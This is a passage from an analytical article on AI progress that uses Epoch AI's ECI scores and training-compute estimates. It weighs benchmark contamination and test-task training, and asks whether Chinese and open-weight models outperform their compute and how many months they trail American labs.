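Changing the format of the questions helped separate the effect of practice from that of leaked answers. On two older benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method is to check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorized answers can't easily explain this, because the questions hadn't changed. On MMLU, the lead vanished when the researchers removed the lettered options, so newer models were better at multiple choice but didn't necessarily know more.

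That skill still has some value, since users also want models that follow a format and answer the question. But if 30 million tokens of practice can erase a developer's lead, the lead isn't good evidence of better general methods. The same may be true of some gains from data filtering. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, the older dataset in the Apple experiments, uses a popular fine-tuning dataset as its example of good text.

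Results on newer benchmarks were mixed. On GPQA, where access to the questions is restricted to prevent leaks, newer models' lead disappeared after practice. Practice removed only a third of the lead on MATH Level 5 and only 19% on MMLU-Pro, where 2.4 points remained. One reason may be that most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

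MMLU-Pro is the main benchmark in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. If training on the test task also accounted for 19% of the shared progress they found, their 7.5-fold estimate would fall to about fivefold. This adjustment is rough because the two studies cover different models and periods. Practice questions that matched MMLU-Pro more closely might have removed more of the lead.

### Public scores and private tests

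A private or newly written test can reveal whether a model relied on leaked questions. A lower score alone doesn't show this, because the new test may be harder, so it is more useful to compare how much scores fall for each developer's models. The table shows two possible results for the large models from Alder and Birch.

| Model | Public test | New test, no tuning | New test, Alder tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
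| Alder Large | 54% | 48% | 40% |
| Birch Large | 42% | 36% | 36% |

If both models lose 6 points, Alder keeps its 12-point lead and its tenfold compute advantage. If Alder's model loses 14 points while the other loses 6, then 8 points of Alder's lead depended on the public questions. The remaining 4 points correspond to a compute advantage of only 2.2 times. If the tests differ greatly in difficulty, researchers should compare logits instead.

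*DeepSeek-R1* compares two versions of Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024, before the AIME 2025 competition. The version Alibaba fine-tuned scored 7.9% on the 2024 problems and 4.6% on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek's version, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 22.3% and 18.1%. Each year has 30 problems, so both versions dropped by about one problem, which could easily be due to chance or a slightly harder competition. These results don't suggest that DeepSeek's version scored much higher because of leaked questions.

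Testing with new questions doesn't reveal whether a model was trained on the test task, because a model that has practiced multiple choice will also do well on new multiple-choice questions. A researcher can look for such training by changing the format or by fine-tuning every model on the same practice material, although outsiders can't fine-tune a closed model without its developer's cooperation.

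A low score in a different subject is weaker evidence of tuning, as Kimi K3 illustrates. K3 scored poorly on FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. But 24 of those benchmarks covered vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them, so K3 may simply be weaker at mathematics rather than tuned to public tests. FrontierMath is also not equally private for every developer, since OpenAI commissioned many of the problems and has had access to them.

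Another result counts against the idea that K3 mainly memorized public questions. K3 ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, where people ask for web pages and vote on the ones the models make. Memorized answers would help little with requests that users write themselves, though intensive practice at making web pages would help.

A clearer test would compare K3 with American models on public coding tasks and on unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If K3's score fell more than the others' on the unpublished tasks, the most likely reason would be tuning to the public ones. Equal drops would suggest that K3's gains came from distillation, reinforcement learning or better data, since gains from all three can carry over to new tasks.

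## Do Chinese and open-weight models beat their compute prediction?

Chinese models released in 2025 mostly scored higher than their training compute would predict when GPT-5 is the reference point. The typical advantage was equivalent to training with about three times as much compute. But errors in the compute estimates could explain all of this advantage, and few American models with known compute are suitable for comparison.

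The test predicts the difference between two models' ECI scores from the ratio of their training compute, then compares the prediction with the actual difference. Epoch AI's table lists ECI scores and training compute for many models released up to December 2025. These scores predate the revision of the index, but the revision moved strong models' scores by only about a point on average, which changes a compute multiplier by a factor of about 1.3.

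### A slope on the ECI scale

The average slope in the Rosetta Stone paper by Epoch AI is 0.168 on a natural-log scale, and one of the paper's capability units is worth 23.8 ECI points. On the public scale, the slope is therefore:

0.168 × 2.303 × 23.8 ≈ 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute

The same conversion gives 6.6 points for the Llama 3.1 family and 11.0 for Llama 2, so a reasonable range is 7 to 11. The conversion also puts the paper's estimate of progress at equal compute at 7.1 points a year.

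This slope comes from twelve Llama models, none of which is a reasoning model, so it might not apply to Chinese models or to the strongest models of 2025. The slope for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family is 8.2 points.

Fitting the Llama families directly to the ECI table gives a slope of 8.5 points for Llama 3.1 but about 15 for Llama 1 and 16 for Llama 2. The table seems to spread weak models further apart than the paper does. Llama 3.1 is the closest of the three to the models compared here, and its slope falls within the range.

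In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days apart, which allows one check at the top of the scale. GPT-5 used an estimated 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b and scored 10.4 points higher, which also implies a slope of 9.2. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate of GPT-5's compute is little better than a guess.

### Four pairs from 2025

GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴. The ratio is 15.7, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.20, so GPT-5 should lead by 1.20 × 9.2, or 11 points. It actually led by 5, with 150.0 to Kimi's 145.1. (When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.)

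Kimi therefore scored 6.1 points more than predicted. Dividing by the slope and converting from logarithms gives a compute multiplier of 10^(6.1/9.2), or 4.6. But Kimi came out three months after GPT-5, and three months of general progress accounts for 1.8 points. Subtracting that leaves 4.3 points and a multiplier of 2.9.

The table repeats the calculation for three more pairs. A negative lead means that the model named first scored lower.

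| Comparison | Compute ratio | Predicted lead | Actual lead | Multiplier | Adjusted for release date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 over Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 for Kimi | 2.9 | 0.04–190 |
| Grok 4 over Qwen3-235B Thinking | 104 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 61 for Qwen | 56 | 0.8–4,000 |
| Grok 4 over GPT-5 | 7.6 | 8.1 | −2.6 | 14 for GPT-5 | 13 | 0.09–1,700 |
| gpt-oss-120b over Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.0 | 0.1 | −5.6 | 4.2 for Qwen | 4.4 | 0.2–77 |

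Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking looks 56 times as compute-efficient as xAI's Grok 4. But GPT-5, which is also American, looks 13 times as efficient as Grok 4, and the Qwen model looks only 4.5 times as efficient as GPT-5. Most of the 56-fold difference is therefore specific to Grok 4, so it isn't strong evidence of a Chinese advantage.

The Rosetta Stone paper uses GPT-5 and Grok 4 to illustrate a different error. The models came out about a month apart, and the paper estimates that their compute differed about fivefold. A researcher who treated that difference as a month of algorithmic progress would calculate an annual factor of 5¹², or more than 240 million.

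The comparison between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B Thinking is the cleanest of the four because both are open-weight reasoning models, released 11 days apart and trained with almost the same amount of compute. The predicted difference in their scores is therefore close to zero at any plausible slope, but Qwen3, the Chinese model, scored 5.6 points higher.

### What the compute errors could hide

The intervals in the table combine errors in compute, ECI scores and the slope. They use the 90% ranges Epoch AI attaches to its compute grades, treat the published ECI intervals as 90% ranges too, and assume all the errors are independent. Every interval includes 1, so all the pairs are consistent with equal efficiency.

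The compute estimates are by far the largest source of error. Those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both rated Speculative, which means they could be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a third of the estimated compute, Kimi's date-adjusted advantage would disappear. A single error could also explain the two most dramatic results. If Epoch AI has overestimated Grok 4's compute tenfold, Qwen's multiplier over Grok 4 falls from 56 to 5.6 and GPT-5's from 13 to 1.3.

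The grades probably overstate the errors in compute estimates for open-weight models, since developers usually disclose parameter and token counts. If the compute figures for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B Thinking are each within a factor of 1.5, the interval for Qwen's multiplier narrows to 1.05–18. This is weak evidence of a real difference, from only two models.

Using a slope of 7 or 11 instead of 9.2 matters less in these pairs. It changes Kimi's multiplier, before the date adjustment, from 4.6 to 3.1 or 5.6. A much lower slope would matter more, and a line fitted to the nine American models of 2025 with known compute, after adjusting for release date, rises only 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, GPT-5 should lead Kimi by 5.4 points, which is almost exactly its actual lead, and the date adjustment would put Kimi slightly below its prediction. But errors in the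 compute estimates flatten that line, and correcting for them with the usual attenuation formula raises the slope to about 7.5, which is between 7 and 11.

### Sorting by country, openness and lab

The next table can show whether these results follow a pattern across a wider set of models. It covers the 19 American and Chinese models from 2025 that have both an ECI score and a compute estimate in Epoch AI's table. The line rises 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute and 7.1 points a year. It passes through GPT-5, so GPT-5's residual is zero.

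| Model | Release (2025) | Compute (FLOP) | ECI | Residual | Multiplier relative to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American, closed** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 | −2.4 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | −10.1 | 0.08 |
| Grok 3 | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 | −14.6 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.2 | −16.7 | 0.02 |
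| **American, open-weight** | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 132.7 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 130.7 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 129.8 | −6.7 | 0.2 |
| **Chinese, open-weight** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | July | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 142.9 | +8.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 | +6.0 | 4.5 |
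| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 144.7 | +5.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | +4.4 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 141.8 | +4.3 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 | +4.3 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K2 | July | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.4 | +3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | April | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.4 | +1.8 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 138.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
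| **Chinese, closed** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-Max | September | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 | +0.6 | 1.2 |

The Chinese models have an average residual of +3.8 points and the American models −6.1. This 9.9-point gap is equivalent to a twelvefold difference in compute. Country alone accounts for 55% of the variation in the residuals, and openness alone for 42%.

Sorting by lab accounts for 68% of the variation, but eight labs will always fit the data better than two countries. Lab adds 13 percentage points to what country explains, while dividing the models at random into the same number of groups would add about 16. Labs within a country therefore differ no more than expected, given how much models from the same lab differ. OpenAI's models range from −16.7 for GPT-4.5 to 0 for GPT-5, largely because GPT-5 is a reasoning model.

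The twelvefold figure greatly exaggerates the country effect, since the three worst residuals belong to American models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No Chinese model in the table used close to that much. If the slope flattens at very high compute, the line overpredicts the capability of those three models, and the error makes American models look inefficient.

Comparing open-weight models avoids most of this problem, because both countries trained them with similar amounts of compute. The Chinese ones lead by 6.8 points, or 5.5-fold. But three of the four American models don't reason at length, while most of the Chinese ones can. Among open-weight reasoning models, the seven Chinese ones lead the only American one, gpt-oss-120b, by 3.6 points on average, or about 2.5-fold.

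There is little sign that openness itself makes a difference. GPT-5, which is closed, and gpt-oss-120b, which is open, have almost identical residuals. American open-weight models average 6 points more than American closed ones, but most of that gap comes from GPT-4.5 and the two Grok models. Qwen3-Max is the only closed Chinese model with a compute estimate, and that estimate is Speculative.

### The missing American models

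The comparison between countries is uneven because 13 of the 19 models are open-weight. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their best models, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. The table therefore compares leading Chinese models with American ones that were often not their developers' best.

The data include none of the efficient small models that American labs sell. GPT-5 mini, for example, has an ECI of 144.2, about a point below Kimi K2 Thinking, but no compute estimate. If OpenAI trained it with a tenth of GPT-5's compute, its multiplier would be 2.3, the same as Kimi K2's. Adding a few such models could remove much of the apparent difference between the countries.

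The scores may also overstate the Chinese models' capabilities. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the index understate the gap between open and closed models. The Rosetta Stone paper tested for such optimization across all developers by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that leading labs had reported with estimates from benchmarks those labs had not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about 2.9 ECI points, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the paper didn't break it down by country. If tuning of that size affected only the Chinese models, it would account for most of their 3.6-point lead over gpt-oss-120b.

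There is also a theoretical reason to expect a small country effect. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that algorithmic secrets leak too easily for a large gap to develop between the US and China, and that the US is probably ahead if there is one. The residuals instead favor China, but the closest comparison, with gpt-oss-120b, suggests a modest difference. Distillation could explain a difference of that size, though analysts quoted in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) consider it only part of the explanation.

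### How many months behind?

Most people discuss the gap between the countries in months instead of ECI points. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. GPT-4 probably accounts for the longest lag, since DeepSeek-V2 came within a quarter of a point of its score 14 months later.

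Any single lag depends heavily on which models happen to have similar scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 in April 2025, and Qwen3-235B Thinking passed it in just over three months. But OpenAI released o3 on the same day, and it scored 146.8. No Chinese model in the table had matched that by December, and the best Chinese score was 145.3. Chinese models' ECI intervals typically extend about three points either way, which is roughly three months of progress at the frontier.

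The compute slope also predicts a lag. The frontier rises by about 13 ECI points a year, so if two countries were equally efficient, the one with less compute would be behind by:

lag in months = 12 × 9.2 × log₁₀(compute ratio) / 13.1

| Compute ratio | Predicted lead (ECI points) | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 4 months |
| 7 | 7.8 | 7 months |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8 months |
| 30 | 13.6 | 12 months |
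| 100 | 18.4 | 17 months |
| 700 | 26.2 | 24 months |

A sevenfold difference in compute would therefore produce a lag of seven months without any Chinese efficiency advantage. For a tenfold difference, uncertainty in the slope and in the pace of the frontier widens the predicted lag to between 5 and 12 months, a range that includes the observed average. A Chinese efficiency advantage is needed to explain the lag only if the compute ratio was well above ten, as it was for Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

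### The lag in 2026

The lag had not changed much by July 2026, when scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the preliminary ECI. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. This figure depends less on the timing of individual releases, but it would be slow to reflect a sudden Chinese advance.

Both figures measure how much earlier American labs had a model as good as K3. Chinese labs can take longer than that to match the current American leader. scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and projected that a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later (90% range 9 to 14 months). scaling01 also thinks the lag as usually measured is too short, partly because American labs were holding back their strongest models and spend longer on safety testing.

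K3 also allows a rough update of the compute test. Kimi K2's compute estimate implies about 16 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same number, its 104 billion active parameters would put its compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP. K3's score would then be 6.6 points above the GPT-5 line extended to July 2026, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 5. With three times as many tokens, the multiplier would be 1.7. So K3 looks much like the Chinese models of 2025, although extending the line by almost a year assumes that general progress continued at the same rate.

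Other assessments are broadly similar. In written testimony for a House select committee hearing on April 16, Kyle Chan wrote that the leading Chinese models were several months or more behind and that American models clearly led in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long agentic tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that the best American model it tested beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. V3.1 is the only Chinese model in the table above with a negative residual, so it may have been an unusually weak example.

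Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months as Chinese labs contend with export controls, less mature chips and a crackdown on distillation. The formula gives a nine-month lag for a twelvefold compute ratio at equal efficiency.

### Does scaling predict a gap of two to three years?

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View make a much stronger claim about Chinese efficiency in an article on a week-long visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs. A Chinese version of the article, 虎嗅网's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), puts China's deployable AI compute at an eighth of America's, and the part available for training at about the American level of mid-2023. They argue that conventional scaling laws would put Chinese models more than two years behind.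 Since the models are only six to eight months behind, they conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

Epoch AI's table supports the premise about compute. The largest Chinese training run in it, for Qwen3-Max in September 2025, used an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had already used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023.

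But a lab two and a half years behind in compute can be less far behind in capability. Qwen3-Max scored 19.5 points higher than GPT-4 despite using less compute. At 7.1 points a year, the general improvement in methods between the two releases accounts for 17.5 of those points. American labs benefited from the same improvement. A Chinese lab would be more than two years behind in capability only if it had both the compute and the methods of 2023.

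The formula for the lag, which assumes that both countries have current methods, predicts a much shorter one. An eightfold compute ratio gives a lag of about 8 months, close to the 6 to 8 months that Azhar and Petrovic report. A 24-fold ratio, the growth in compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4, gives only 12 months. A lag of two to three years would require a ratio between roughly 700 and 18,000.

The claimed efficiency advantage is also too small to reduce a lag of two to three years to six to eight months. That would take a gain of at least 16 months, and at the frontier's pace, four to seven times as much effective compute is worth about five to seven months. Apart from the lag, a four- to sevenfold advantage is more plausible, since three of the ten Chinese models in the table have multipliers of at least 3.5 relative to GPT-5. But the median is 2.9, and the comparison with gpt-oss-120b gives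 2.5.

Some of the article's evidence concerns the efficiency of running models, not of training them. It reports that DeepSeek's compressed attention cuts a model's working memory by 93%, and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses a tenth of its predecessor's memory when answering. These savings make models cheaper to run, which matters to a country short of chips. They don't by themselves raise a model's score for a given amount of training compute, so they wouldn't appear as positive residuals. The article's account of how methods spread is more relevant. It reports that DeepSeek's attention method was in use across the Chinese industry within a year, and that several labs adopt only changes that improve efficiency by at least 20%. Four such changes would double a lab's efficiency if their gains multiplied, but American labs can also read about most of them.

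## Which compute ratio to compare

The lag formula needs only the ratio of the two sides' compute, which can be measured in several ways. The tests on 2025 models used the compute for each model's final training run. A researcher could instead compare how much two companies spend on compute in a year, or how many AI chips two countries have. These ratios can differ severalfold for the same labs, which changes how efficient each lab looks.

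### Experiments and final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Some of it went to final runs, which produced the models they released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
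|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the training compute of models released about a quarter after the spending, because companies pay for compute months before a release. They used the hardware method in reverse to work out how many chip-hours each run needed, and multiplied that number by the price of a chip-hour.

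A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips takes 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilization and costs $2.5 million at $2.25 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, mostly with utilization of 15–35% and prices of $1.50–3.00. They assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning, but the main text gives the range as 5–20% and the appendix gives it as 1–10%.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because its video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated spending on final runs and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed R&D figure covers only compute bought from outside providers.

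The shares also measure spending rather than operations performed. Chips often sit idle during experiments while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next job. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilization of its final runs, those runs would account for 17.5% of its R&D operations, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

### One pair of labs, three residuals

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on R&D compute as a whole. Suppose MiniMax's best model trails OpenAI's by 7.6 ECI points, equivalent to the average Chinese lag of seven months. The table applies the slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute to both ratios, treating dollars as a stand-in for FLOP. The last row uses the sixfold American lead in total compute that Rhodium Group expects in 2027 if export controls are not robustly enforced.

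| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Predicted lead for OpenAI | MiniMax's residual | MiniMax's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 15 | 10.8 | +3.2 | 2.2 |
| All R&D compute | 35 | 14.3 | +6.6 | 5.2 |
| National compute | 6 | 7.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

MiniMax looks about twice as efficient as OpenAI on the first ratio, five times as efficient on the second and slightly less efficient on the third. The assumed 7.6-point gap affects all three multipliers but not their ratios to one another. Switching from final-run compute to R&D compute always multiplies MiniMax's advantage by 22.6/9.6, or 2.4, because MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D money on final runs than OpenAI did, by that same factor.

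That factor is sensitive to the data used. Without the Hailuo models, the ratio for final runs rises to 28 and MiniMax's multiplier on that measure rises to 4.1, not far below the 5.2 for R&D compute. The R&D figure is also in doubt, because Epoch AI says elsewhere that MiniMax's $142 million in R&D compute spending covers only three quarters of 2025. A full year at that rate would reduce the R&D ratio to 26 and the multiplier to 3.9.

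Applying the 9.2-point slope to R&D budgets is a further assumption, because it comes from a single developer's final runs. A lab with ten times the budget can make its final run ten times as large and also do ten times as many experiments. If those experiments improve its methods, the slope on budgets should be steeper than 9.2, and MiniMax's residual would be larger.

### Paying for experiments or borrowing the results

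Leaving out the compute used for experiments makes a lab that runs many of them look too efficient. In the example of the two imaginary labs, Alder Large outscored Birch Large by 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose Alder also used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to find its training recipe, while Birch used only 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments. Alder's total is then five times Birch's. On the original line, a fivefold difference in compute accounts for 8.4 of the 12 points, so Alder's advantage in compute efficiency shrinks from tenfold to twofold.

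Now suppose Birch learns Alder's recipe and trains a new model that scores the same as Alder Large, again using 10²⁵ FLOP for the final run and 10²⁵ for experiments. The labs look equally efficient on final-run compute, but Birch looks five times as efficient on total compute, even though Alder used its own compute to discover the recipe. Counting experiments therefore corrects for a lab's own research but makes a lab that copies look more efficient.

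If copying saves many experiments, labs behind the frontier should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, and Denain and Wu connect it with the company's alleged distillation of Claude. But Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and so is MiniMax's if the Hailuo models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Still, the figures suggest that both Chinese companies run many experiments of their own, despite any copying.

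### What companies spend in a year

A company's total compute also includes what it uses to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to R&D and $2.7 billion to running its models for users. The estimate relies on The Information's reporting, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. MiniMax spent $180 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $192 million in the first half.

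Ho used these figures to find a more than tenfold gap between Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. If the Chinese companies kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, the ratio was about 11 for all compute and 7 for R&D compute. But MiniMax and Z.ai are separate labs, and each has to pay for its own experiments. Anthropic spent about 28 times as much on all compute as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai.

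Anthropic's compute spending has since grown to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

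But a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of compute. The third-quarter bill included $5 billion in commitments for short-term capacity, which cost Anthropic much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A regression on spending would count the higher price as extra compute and make Anthropic look less efficient.

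The ratio also depends on whether compute is measured over a whole year or at the end of it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, 2.4 times Anthropic's total. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of that year OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.19 million, a ratio of 1.5. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI's predicted lead is 3.4 ECI points using the spending ratio and 1.5 using the chip ratio.

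### Why national chip stocks predict poorly

The gap between the countries' hardware is very large. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, according to Epoch AI.

Individual data centers show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and calculated how many Huawei chips would fill them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site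 will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Even so, Horinger is large enough to train any of the Chinese models in the 2025 comparison. At 30% utilization, it could perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Kimi K2 Thinking in about two days, and GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. China's stock of chips therefore didn't directly limit the size of these final runs. Their size depended more on how many chips each lab could get and what else it needed them for.

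Most chips are never used for a frontier lab's training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and both use chips to recommend content and advertisements. OpenAI used roughly 11% of an estimated 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and about half of that served customers. If OpenAI's final training runs still took a tenth of its R&D compute, as in 2024, they used about 0.5% of the world's capacity.

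The number of competing labs also affects the comparison. Suppose one country has six million chips and five leading labs that each use 10% of them, while another has one million chips and a single leading lab that uses 30%. The national ratio is 6, but the ratio between leading labs is 2 (600,000 to 300,000). The predicted lead is 7.2 ECI points using the national ratio and 2.8 using the lab ratio.

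Ownership can be misleading too. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and these don't appear in China's domestic stock. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this remote access at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, which is more than Huawei's output for the year. It put the figure for the end of 2027 at 2.8 million. The November 2026 export controls target this kind of access.

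Chips with the same rated computing power may also differ in how useful they are for training. Half of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026 are a version designed for processing users' prompts, according to Epoch AI. Chinese chips have less mature software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

National stocks also have a statistical weakness. Every lab in a country has the same value at a given date, so the stock can't explain why Alibaba's models differ from DeepSeek's. A regression on American and Chinese labs at a single date couldn't distinguish the effect of the stock from any other difference between the two countries. Adding more years would help only if the ratio between the stocks changed substantially.

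### Do total budgets explain the lag?

Ho argues that total compute largely determines which companies can compete at the frontier. The compute used in the final training run is by itself a poor guide to capability, since GPT-5 scored 12.8 ECI points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the training compute. OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025. At that pace it nearly doubled between the two releases, which would predict a gain of about 2.5 points at the usual slope. Total capacity therefore moved in the same direction as capability, but it accounts for only a small part of the gain.

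The other part of the case is that the Chinese lag has stayed steady. In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere. If that difference had continued for two years, the ratio of non-Chinese to Chinese training compute would have grown by a factor of 2.7, adding almost four months to the predicted lag. The measured lag did not grow that much. Ho weakly guesses that the gap in total compute stayed about the same, which would explain why the capability gap did too.

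But a steady lag would also fit a widening compute gap that Chinese labs offset through distillation or better methods. Distinguishing the two explanations would require several years of budgets from labs in both countries, and Ho acknowledges that the data are too thin. The breakdown of R&D compute covers only three companies, each for one period. A regression with an intercept, a slope and a term for country would fit three points exactly, leaving no residuals to interpret. It would also omit Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made all the Chinese models in the 2025 comparison.

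Epoch AI has capacity estimates for five American labs, but these are not much better for fitting a slope. OpenAI had the most compute, but only 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which had the least. That ratio predicts a difference of about 4 ECI points, not much more than the uncertainty in many models' scores. Errors in the capacity estimates would also flatten the slope by roughly 30%. Google DeepMind's 90% interval, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

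Stock market listings are the most likely source of better data. Anthropic's listing has already provided a budget for 2026, but Epoch AI's table has no training compute estimate for any Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers can therefore compare Anthropic's recent models with its spending, but can't yet tell how much of that spending went into those models.
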